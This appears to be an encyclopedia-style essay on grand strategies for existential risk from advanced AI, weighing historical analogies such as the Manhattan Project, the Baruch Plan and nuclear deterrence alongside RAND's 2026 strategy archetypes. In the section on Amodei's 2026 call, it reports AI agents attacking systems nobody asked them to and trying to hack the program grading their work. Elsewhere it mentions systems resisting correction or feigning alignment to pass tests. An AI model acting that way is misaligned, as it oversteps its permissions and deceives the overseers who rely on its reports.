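# Grand strategy for existential risk from advanced AI, and the historical analogies used to argue for it

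## What grand strategy is, and how a historical analogy argues for one

A grand strategy is a long-term plan that directs all of an actor's military, economic, diplomatic and technical means to one overriding aim. Historians and officials mostly use the term for states at war or in a long rivalry. Some people who work on artificial intelligence now apply it to advanced AI, which they think could cause a global catastrophe. They think ordinary regulation is too small or too slow to prevent one, and that governments should respond on the scale of a war effort.

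No state has faced existential risk from advanced AI before, so advocates of a grand strategy argue from episodes that resemble it. The usual ones are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; the American war economy of the 1940s; the Apollo moon landings; the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy; nuclear deterrence; and the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped pay to rebuild western Europe. How well these episodes support a strategy depends on what happened in each and on what kind of argument a historical comparison is.

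### The feared catastrophes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who link advanced AI to existential risk usually have one of four dangers in mind.

The first risk is loss of control. Developers train models instead of writing out their rules, so they cannot simply look up how a model will act in a new situation, and a very capable system with aims its developers never intended might resist correction. The second risk, misuse, is more familiar. A small group could use a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The third is war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a wide concern among scholars that AI could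 upset the balance of power and make conflict between great powers more likely. The fourth is seizure of power, in which a government, a company or a faction inside one gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

Company leaders and governments have publicly acknowledged these fears. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, joined several hundred researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Many experts still think such outcomes are unlikely.

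The four dangers call for different remedies. A state has reason to hurry if it fears a rival's victory, but to slow down if it fears losing control of its own systems. Much of the disagreement over which historical episode fits AI stems from this conflict.

### Aim, strategy and project

The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart wrote in *Strategy* (1954) that the role of grand strategy is to direct all the resources of a nation, or of a group of allies, towards the political aim of a war. Armies were one instrument among several, and planners also had to consider the peace that would follow. The historian Paul Kennedy extended the idea to peacetime in *Grand Strategies in War and Peace* (1991). He thought grand strategy lay mainly in the ability of a nation's leaders to combine military and non-military means to serve its long-term interests.

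*The Mythology of Grand Strategy* (Milevski, 2012) contrasts the broad view with the narrower one of the political scientist Robert Art, for whom a grand strategy sets a nation's goals and then specifies how its military power can best serve them. A paper on AI that followed Art's definition would contain little about firms, research budgets or standards.

Scholars also disagree about what kind of thing a grand strategy is. *Beyond the Buzzword* (Silove, 2017) found three meanings in use. A "grand plan" is a detailed scheme that individuals deliberately draw up. A "grand principle" is a guiding idea that leaders consciously hold and apply case by case. "Grand behaviour" is a pattern in what a state does over many years, whether or not anyone planned it. All three are long-term, concern the state's highest priorities and cover every branch of statecraft. Nearly all proposals for AI are grand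 plans of the kind that *What Is Grand Strategy?* (2018) calls blueprints, which are broad visions that their authors hope a future government will adopt. Those that appeal to history often cite behaviour that looks like a plan only in hindsight.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane* (2016) argues that a grand strategy coordinating an entire nation's resources is unachievable, and that attempting one could militarise domestic policy. It keeps the concept for planning across the whole of government rather than the whole of society. Advocates of a war effort for AI generally want planning across the whole of society, since private companies own most of what matters. The same kind of plan for any coalition of actors, which may include firms and non-profits, is called macro strategy.

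A good deal of confusion comes from mixing up three levels.

| Level | United States, 1941–45 | United States, early Cold War | Advanced AI (one possible version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Defeat Germany, Italy and Japan | Limit Soviet power without a third world war | Reach superintelligence, or refrain from it, without an existential catastrophe |
| Strategy | Beat Germany first, supply the allies, turn industry to war production | Containment | An agreement among states to limit the training of the largest models |
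| Project | The Manhattan Project | The Marshall Plan | Devices that check what the chips in a data centre are doing |

The Manhattan Project sits on the bottom row. It had a single technical goal and served a strategy that other people had made. That strategy did not depend on the project, since Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the first test of the bomb. So a call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" leaves the two upper rows blank. Two people could support the same laboratory with the same budget, one to reach superintelligence before China does and the other to learn how to keep any such system under control.

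### The parts of an argument from analogy

A comparison becomes an argument when someone infers a further likeness from accepted ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: one case (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and no one has found a general rule that separates good analogical arguments from bad ones.

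Counting the likenesses between two cases is not enough to show that what is true of one is true of the other. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Yet the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set stricter conditions, two of which matter for policy. First, the features that the two cases share must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. Second, the properties and causes that produced that feature in the source must not be known to be missing from the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal condition as a little too strict, because it would rule out good analogies in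 mathematics and others that rest on strong correlation. The condition seems about right for political advice, because anyone who recommends a measure assumes that it will cause the intended result.

An argument from history for an AI policy has three parts: features the two cases share, a causal claim about what produced the old outcome, and a transfer of that claim to AI. One example is the suggestion that governments should fund AI safety research as they once funded the atomic bomb. The shared feature is an urgent technical problem that needs many scientists and a lot of money. The causal claim is that concentrated money under a single command produced the bomb. The transfer is that the same arrangement would produce safe AI. Hatz notes that critics of nuclear comparisons usually object that the two technologies differ too much, which disputes the shared features. The causal claim deserves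 at least as much suspicion, because each episode used in these analogies happened only once and historians still argue over why it went as it did.

A government that picks a grand strategy by analogy cannot try it out first, but a scientist can test an analogy by experiment. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid, and asked for an experiment to test this.

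An argument from historical analogy may aim to show that a conclusion is probable, or only that it deserves serious consideration. A weaker analogy is enough for the second aim. The Baruch Plan, for example, might be an excellent reason to study international control of AI even if it is a poor reason to expect such control to succeed.

### How decision-makers misuse the past

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong concluded that historical analogies shaped the Johnson administration's decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Some sceptics think leaders cite history only to sell decisions they have already made, but Khong found that officials used analogies to define the situation, judge the stakes, and assess each option's chances of success, morality and dangers. The Korean War mattered most. Officials took it as a reason to intervene and, because China had entered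 that war when American troops came near its border, as a reason to escalate by steps. Khong drew on cognitive psychology to explain why they reasoned so poorly: people tend to choose a precedent that comes easily to mind, often because of a superficial similarity, and keep relying on it even when the evidence turns against it.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course for mid-career officials, had made a similar diagnosis in *Thinking in Time* (1986). A review of the book in The New York Review of Books lists six habits that they thought made up the usual way of deciding: acting before looking, leaning on fuzzy analogies, ignoring an issue's past, leaving presumptions unexamined, stereotyping the people and organisations involved, and failing to see a choice as one in a sequence. They advised officials to write down what they know, what is unclear and what they merely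 presume, and then to list the similarities and differences between the old case and the new. Donato (2024) reports in *A Framework for Foresight* that May wanted at least three of each before the discussion moved on.

Listing the differences between two cases can mislead too. In 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote the president a nine-page memo asking whether France's defeat in Vietnam offered a useful comparison, and found differences nearly everywhere. France had fought for a colony with half a million troops, under an unstable government and in a war that was unpopular at home, while the United States had a small commitment and a president who had just won a landslide. But Bundy had compared America at the start of its war with France at the end of its own. According to The New York Review of Books, much of the contrast would have disappeared if he had used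 the France of 1950 or 1951. People who argue about AI from historical analogies also choose which year of the old case to use, and they seldom defend that choice.

The 1976 swine flu programme is closer to the AI debate, because officials acted against a catastrophe that might never come. That February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine influenza virus in four recruits, one of whom had died, at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which by the estimates of the time had killed some 20 million people. By March investigators had found thirteen sick men and signs of infection in up to 500 recruits at the camp, but no spread between people anywhere else. Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg later reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair*. Most of the experts who met on 10 March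 seem to have put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between two and twenty percent, but they did not share these odds. President Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December after an apparent excess of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among the vaccinated.

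The comparison did not meet Hesse's causal condition. The two viruses were alike in type, but nobody had evidence that the type explained the number of deaths in 1918, which was what frightened people. Laboratories could not yet test how deadly a virus was, and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims.

Accounts of the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, including those by participants, disagree about who introduced the comparison with 1918. *The Swine Flu Affair* traces it to the CDC's press briefing. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) maintain that the CDC, which Sencer directed at the time, played the comparison down and that a health department official raised it in a memo to the White House. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory, writes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus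 Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that no one at the March meeting equated the new virus with 1918, though the press did so freely. An analogy can apparently shape a policy without anyone having argued for the analogy.

Sencer and Millar still defend the decision. They argue that overreaction is the better mistake when lives are at stake, and that a government that waited for proof of spread would have vaccinated too late. That is a fair case for making the vaccine, and it does not depend on the comparison with 1918. It is a weaker case for vaccinating everyone before the virus had been found outside one camp, and one committee member proposed a stockpile instead. Neustadt and May named one of their tests after Russell Alexander, who sat on that committee. The test is the question of what new evidence would change the present presumption. Anyone who proposes a crash programme for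 AI could usefully answer it in advance.

### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear history

Nuclear weapons are the most common source of analogies in this field. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the wider web for English-language work on AI risk or governance that explicitly draws on nuclear history, and kept 43 pieces. She sorted them by the problem each one addresses.

One area of research examines how societies cope with a dangerous invention before they understand it, using the first years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control. A second covers security and rivalry between states, and draws on deterrence theory and efforts to stop the spread of weapons. A third covers international institutions and treaties. In this work, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that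 inspects nuclear sites, is often proposed as a model and often criticised. The fourth and newest area covers safety rules within one country. It draws on the regulation and liability law of nuclear power, and is the most optimistic of the four.

The same differences recur across all four areas. AI is software, which people can copy and hide, while a nuclear bomb needs rare materials. AI also has uses throughout the economy and changes faster than institutions do. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. Verification, or checking that other parties are keeping an agreement, looks much harder for AI. Nothing has yet produced the kind of shared alarm that followed Hiroshima.

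Hatz's main finding is that these differences matter less than critics suppose, because authors mostly use the analogy for purposes other than copying an institution. They use it as a source of concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry precisely, and as a source of warnings about what fails. They also use it to widen the range of options that people will discuss. If serious statesmen once considered handing atomic energy to an international body, a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss. She argues that none of these three uses requires the close similarity that copying an institution would.

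This seems right for concepts and for wider options. Widening the options matches the modest use of analogy, in which a precedent shows only that an idea is worth considering. Warnings are different because they depend on a past cause still being at work. Hatz cites the argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that AI proposals with the same flaw should be expected to meet the same response. Like any other transfer from a past case, that lesson can fail if the cause at work in 1946 is not at work now.

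Hatz's sample also favors writers who find the nuclear analogy useful. She excluded pieces that discuss the comparison without working through a nuclear case or theory, and pieces that make no recommendations, so a writer who thinks the whole comparison worthless is unlikely to be included. Her review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but much weaker evidence that using it has led them to true conclusions.

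### Six questions for each case

Before drawing a lesson for AI from a historical episode, it seems worth asking whether the differences Hatz collected apply to it and whether its cause carries over to AI, as Hesse requires.

1. Was the goal known and testable? A bomb explodes or it does not, and a crew returns from the moon or is lost. Researchers have no comparable test that would show a superintelligence to be safe.
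2. Who held the means, the state or private firms? A government can redirect its own arsenals by order. It has to buy, regulate or seize what belongs to companies.
3. Was there a physical bottleneck that outsiders could see? Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large. The nearest thing in AI is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, although chips give off no radiation and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it.
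4. Did the danger come from a rival or from the technology itself? If from a rival, arriving first may bring safety. If from the technology, the winner of the race is the first to be exposed.
5. Did the parties agree on the danger? The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only after both superpowers could destroy each other, and some of the authors Hatz reviewed doubt that rivals will accept limits on AI before they share a comparable understanding.
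6. How did the effort end? Some reached their goal and closed. Others failed, lost their funding, or carried on after the reason for them had gone, and these rarely lend their names to new proposals.

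## Strategies proposed for advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

Most large-scale plans for advanced AI are versions of three strategies. Under strategic advantage, the United States, alone or with allies, takes over or closely directs its leading AI companies, builds superintelligence first and uses its lead to stop others from getting dangerous systems. Under cooperative development, private companies keep building advanced AI, but laws and international agreements require them to meet common safety standards, and careful developers use their best systems to defend everyone against careless developers. Under a global moratorium, states agree to stop training models above a certain level of capability until researchers know how to make them safe, and they monitor one another's data centres for violations.

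Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for strategic advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He thought democratic allies needed a healthy lead to give them room for mistakes during the dangerous period, and that only American leadership offered a realistic way to stop the technology spreading. Campaign groups such as PauseAI want a moratorium. Cooperative development is closest to what Western governments had begun to do by 2024, with safety institutes, summits and voluntary commitments.

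### Timelines and the difficulty of alignment

The choice of strategy depends mainly on how soon superintelligence will arrive and how hard it is to align an AI system, meaning to get it to pursue the aims its developers intend.

If superintelligence is at least twenty years away, cooperative development looks best even if alignment is hard. Legislators and researchers have time to learn, no single government holds all the power, and people get the benefits of AI along the way. If superintelligence is less than about five years away and alignment is fairly easy, the case for strategic advantage is stronger, because laws would come too late, criminals and hostile states would soon have dangerous tools, and the winner of the race could probably control what it had built. If alignment is very hard and time is short, only a moratorium helps, because the winner would lose control along with everyone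 else. If only a year or two remains, there is a case for a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because societies could not prepare for misuse or war in time.

Choosing a strategy is difficult if alignment is moderately hard, because a system that only pretended to share its developers' aims might pass the ordinary tests. A government then could not tell whether moving quickly would help or do harm. Governments' choices also affect the timeline, since a state that starts a crash programme because it expects a short race makes the race shorter.

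Recent estimates of when superintelligence could arrive have moved earlier. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts now think it could arrive in 2027. Cooperative development is at its weakest as a strategy when the timeline is that short, unless somebody first finds a way to lengthen it.

### RAND's search for a national strategy

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s, has published the longest run of work on AI grand strategy. Its starting complaint was that the United States had policies for AI but no strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), Mazarr and Agachi note that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed short- and medium-term steps for keeping an American lead in AI. They wanted a plan to guide the whole country through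 an industrial revolution. They surveyed existing strategy documents, set out six model strategies as aids to thinking, and recommended "no-regret" steps that make sense whichever strategy a government later picks. They expected national power to come from applying AI to thousands of ordinary tasks in business, government and the army, perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim.

The papers of 2026 deal more directly with AGI and what follows it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for something people on opposite sides could accept, and argue that humanity needs two things before it can enjoy the benefits of AI: institutions and tools that let people live alongside AI and still run their own affairs, and a global security architecture, meaning enough stability among rival powers for anyone to build those institutions. Each depends on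 the other, so a government cannot postpone safety until it has dealt with its rivals, or the reverse.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reject the choice between winning the race and slowing it. They worry about the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because a government that believes this has reason to cut corners or attack a rival that seems about to win. They would have the United States make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, since a country that can survive coming second has less reason to panic. Their model is the Cold War, when both superpowers came to hold nuclear forces that could ride out a surprise attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another essay by RAND staff,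 takes a similar position, proposing mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), under which rivals would disable any state's bid for AI dominance.

Rideout is better suited to a threat from a rival than to an AI system that escapes its developers, because a hardened data centre would protect the system as well as the country. Resilience would still limit the damage, but it would not show whether the next model was safe to train.

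In September 2026 RAND published a longer paper recommending a strategy of "Freedom of Action" (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). The paper starts from the premise that nobody yet knows which strategy is right, so the United States should spend money now to be able to choose later. Much of the money would go on the human-AI ecosystem and security architecture that Predd and colleagues called for. The security architecture would include technology to verify agreements and monitor who is using how much compute. The rest would pay for remaking the national security agencies and for helping citizens, firms and officials respond to a crisis.

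The paper sorts the possible strategies into seven archetypes.

- Dominance: the United States leads AI development and suppresses other programmes.
- Co-development: the United States leads a consortium that includes China. The members pool compute, share control and monitor one another while they build a safe superintelligence.
- Preparedness: governments and firms coordinate informally through voluntary commitments, phased releases, independent testing and incident reports, and they build up the capacity to recover from accidents.
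- Moratorium: states halt development above set thresholds worldwide, with verification.
- Deterrence: the United States stops its own frontier work above set thresholds and uses every means, including force, to prevent or destroy foreign programmes.
- Continuity of society: after every attempt at prevention has failed, the United States builds scattered, self-sustaining settlements in which some people could survive a hostile AI.
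- Acceleration: the government leaves safety to markets and rapid trial and error, on the view that holding AI back is more dangerous than building it.

RAND groups dominance with co-development and preparedness as strategies of coexistence, presumably because all three end with people living alongside superintelligence. Dominance differs greatly from the other two, however, because the rest of the world would have to coexist with American superintelligence on American terms. RAND also uses "deterrence" in an unusual sense. Under MAIM, each side threatens the other and may keep developing AI up to a point, whereas in RAND's version the United States gives up superintelligence and polices everyone else.

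### Two settings of the five uncertainties

The choice among the seven strategies depends on five uncertainties. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 32 combinations of answers. Two opposite combinations illustrate the reasoning.

| Uncertainty | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Yes | No |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | No | Yes |
| Can states agree to restrain development? | Yes | No |
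| Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage? | No | Yes |
| Can technology controls suppress other programmes? | Yes | No |
| Archetypes that fit best | Moratorium, with deterrence in reserve | Acceleration, with some preparedness |

A moratorium fits setting A best. In this setting the danger is near, so anything that buys time is worth more. Coexistence with superintelligence is impossible, which rules out every strategy that ends in building it: dominance, co-development, preparedness and acceleration. States can agree on limits, and they give up little by stopping because none of them could turn a lead into lasting control. If one state refused to sign, the United States could fall back on deterrence, because controls can stop a foreign programme.

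Acceleration fits setting B better than dominance does. The danger is far off and coexistence is possible, so building and using AI looks attractive. States cannot agree on restraint, which rules out both a moratorium and a consortium with China. Dominance requires both gaining a decisive advantage and holding rivals down. The advantage is within reach, but nobody can hold rivals down, so the United States might get ahead and still be unable to keep others from catching up. The voluntary measures of preparedness would add a precaution that imposes little burden.

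Small changes in the answers have large effects on which strategy is best. In setting A it is a treaty, but if states turn out to be unable to agree on one, the best remaining strategy is deterrence, which could mean bombing another country's data centres. If controls also turn out not to work, only the survival settlements are left.

The answers are also linked. A lead big enough to dictate terms to the world would probably be big enough to shut down other programmes, so setting B's combination of a reachable advantage and useless controls is slightly implausible. States will also find restraint easier if they all believe that coexistence is impossible. Beliefs may matter as much as facts, since a government that wrongly expects a decisive advantage may still race for it.

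### The price of keeping options open

Some preparations help in nearly every scenario. Knowing where the world's AI chips are would help a government pursue a moratorium, a consortium or a campaign of sabotage, so one that cannot yet choose among them loses little by finding out. RAND's advice covers such measures well. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stresses that they are expensive. He thinks American policy is currently closest to acceleration, and likens it to putting everything into a car's engine and nothing into brakes or seatbelts. His company has a stake in the argument, but a government that puts off choosing keeps its options open only if it has paid for at least some of these preparations.

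Other preparations conflict. A state that pursues dominance needs secrecy and speed, and both make rivals less willing to share control with it later. Moving from cooperative development to a moratorium is much easier than moving from a race to cooperation, because a government can tighten rules it already has. Ending a moratorium carries a risk known as hardware overhang. If chips keep improving during the halt, the first developers to resume could advance very suddenly.

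The same conflict arises among people who want a pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) favors a global pause, hopefully lasting decades; *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes a version that delays superintelligence until 2040. If governments never agree to a pause, his fallback is for safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their lead over the next competitor allows, perhaps six months, and spend that time on alignment research with the most advanced systems they dare to use. "SURA" is his name for the view that such companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever their competitors do. He objects that a company that stops alone gives up the lead the fallback needs, in return for a very small increase in the chance of a global pause, or none. The objection depends on how small that increase is. A dramatic halt by a leading company might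 persuade a government that reports had not, but nobody has tried one on that scale.

Delay has a price too. Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile when

p × G > C + L

where p is the chance that new evidence arrives in time and changes the decision, G is the gain from the better decision, C is the cost of keeping the alternatives ready, and L is the harm those alternatives suffer in the meantime. L is easy to forget. As researchers find more efficient methods, a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability, so a limit based on large data centres catches fewer of the projects it is meant to stop. A short timeline lowers p as well, because less evidence can arrive before the decision is due.

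If engineers need three years to build the devices that would verify a moratorium, and superintelligence is four years away, a government can wait at most one year before funding the work. If it waits two, the devices will come too late for a verified moratorium, however much it spends afterwards. If superintelligence is only a year away, as those of Croxton's experts with the shortest timelines think possible, it is already too late unless something slows the developers down. Waiting is in practice a choice to accelerate, because companies keep building in the meantime.

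A different objection is that Freedom of Action aims both to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with control over its own future, and these aims can conflict. Cibralic argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026) that leaders should not trade one off against the other. On this view, leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but they owe everyone a duty to prevent catastrophic and irreversible harm. That duty should determine which strategies are permissible, and national interest should then decide among them. This would probably rule out a reckless race for dominance even if the United States were likely to win. The rule is less helpful if every strategy carries some risk of irreversible harm, because leaders would then have to compare risks. Even a moratorium might carry such a risk if it allowed a dictatorship to build superintelligence in secret.

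### The call to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI business, agreed almost at once. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also lists leaders at Google as supporters. A few days before Amodei's call, an Anthropic researcher had resigned publicly, warning of the threat to humanity.

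Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. With current models, he wrote, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

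Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes have, so that they could verify its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to negotiate an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. For the speed limit, he cited the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side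 keep its deterrent.

The missile treaties are a useful precedent for limiting a competition between rivals without ending it, but they are less useful on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot see what researchers and models do inside a data centre, which is what a speed limit on self-improvement would restrict. The superpowers also capped their missiles when they were roughly level, while Amodei presents pacing as compatible with keeping the American lead. Beijing may see this as an offer to make its disadvantage permanent, as the Soviet Union is said to have seen the Baruch Plan.

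At home, critics questioned his motives. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya as saying that the plan would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Others welcomed the change of tone. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that the industry might judge itself by its years without a crash, as airlines do.

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. In his view, whoever wins with AI wins, and the people asking for a slowdown were a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 29 September he hosted the industry's leaders, including Amodei and Musk, for lunch at the White House and promised never to "stifle" the technology. He then announced a voluntary accord and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber,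 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Under the accord, six companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On RAND's list, this is the lightest form of preparedness, combined with a policy of acceleration.

Some of Amodei's plan has gone ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,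 noted on 2 December that OpenAI also wants to pace. The evaluators and the hotline make AI development easier to monitor but do not slow it, and the speed limits are still a proposal.

Amodei proposes pacing AI development, but he still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China while negotiating with it. His plan is best understood as cooperative development that tries to gain the time it needs, though the chip controls add an element of strategic advantage.

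### The history behind each strategy

Advocates tend to cite the episode in which their preferred kind of strategy seems to have worked, or at least won serious support. The table leaves out the American war economy, Apollo and the Marshall Plan because people cite them mainly for their size and organisation, and a government could mount an effort of that size in support of several different strategies.

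| Strategy | Episode or practice cited | Lesson drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance, or strategic advantage | Manhattan Project | A democracy that concentrates money and talent can get a decisive weapon first |
| Co-development | Baruch Plan; CERN, the European physics laboratory | States can put a dangerous or costly technology under shared control |
| Preparedness | Airline safety | An industry can treat every serious failure as unacceptable and still grow |
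| Pacing, as Amodei proposes it | Cold War missile caps; bank supervisors | Rivals can limit a competition without ending it, and insiders can check compliance |
| Moratorium | Nuclear test bans and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | States will forgo a weapon if others do so under inspection |
| Deterrence, including MAIM | Nuclear deterrence | A credible threat can stop a rival from making the first move |
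| AGI Rideout | The steadying of the Cold War nuclear rivalry | A state that can survive a rival's lead has less reason to rush or attack |
| Continuity of society | No standard example; Cold War civil defence is the nearest | Some people can survive if they prepare beforehand |
| Acceleration | The Industrial Revolution, in Trump's comparison | The gains are too large for a government to hold back |
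| Freedom of Action | No single episode | A government should pay to keep several strategies available |

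## The Manhattan Project as a model for building AI or making it safe

People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first usually cite the Manhattan Project, as do some people who want the government to make AI safe. Both groups propose a crash programme, meaning a state-funded effort that spends heavily and runs several approaches at once to reach a technical goal quickly. The precedent fits building AI better than making it safe, because heavy spending helps most when engineers can measure how close they are to the goal.

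### How the project worked

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in December 1938, and physicists soon saw that a chain of these splittings might power a bomb. The American government was slow to act. Philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) puts its spending over the first three years of official interest at only $15 million. The head of its uranium committee filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his own scientists. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in charge, and the work got very high priority for scarce materials. Over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

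By the end of August 1945 the bomb had cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 percent of American GDP. That June the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. The project was still a small part of the war effort, and the United States spent three times as much on tanks.

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on making the explosive material. A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower mass. Nobody knew which method would work best, so the project built one plant that pushed uranium gas through porous barriers and another that bent streams of uranium atoms with magnets. Late in the war it added a third method, thermal diffusion, and ran the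 methods in series, using each for the stage of enrichment that suited it. Meanwhile, reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists could extract far more easily than uranium-235.

Impurities made plutonium react too early in a simple bomb, so the designers at Los Alamos had to learn to crush a ball of it with precisely shaped explosives. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

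| Part of the project | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium separation) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Everything else, including materials and aircraft | 12% |

By Ord's figures, all the scientific work came to about 8 percent of the project's total cost. He warns that this share understates the work's importance, because scientists were cheap to hire but very scarce, and no country could have trained many more of the best ones before the war ended.

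Groves and the Army also controlled what people knew. The historian of science Steven Shapin describes how the Army vetted staff, fenced off sites, censored communications and told people only what they needed for their own jobs. Most of the workforce never learned what it was making. Congress knew little more. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, recounts that the early money came from President Roosevelt's discretionary funds. When Vannevar Bush, the president's chief science administrator, sought approval for the full effort in 1942, he guessed that it would cost $400 million. The budget grew to about five times that.

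### A state project to reach AGI first

The best-known AI version of the Manhattan Project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. He predicted that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that a few hundred of the best researchers would move to a secure site. He imagined that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. The companies' relationship with the government would be closer to Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon than to outright nationalisation.

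Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. Dubach checked them in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. No laboratories had merged, and Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he had predicted. Some of the deadlines are in 2028 or later, so Dubach considers the verdict on the political forecasts provisional.

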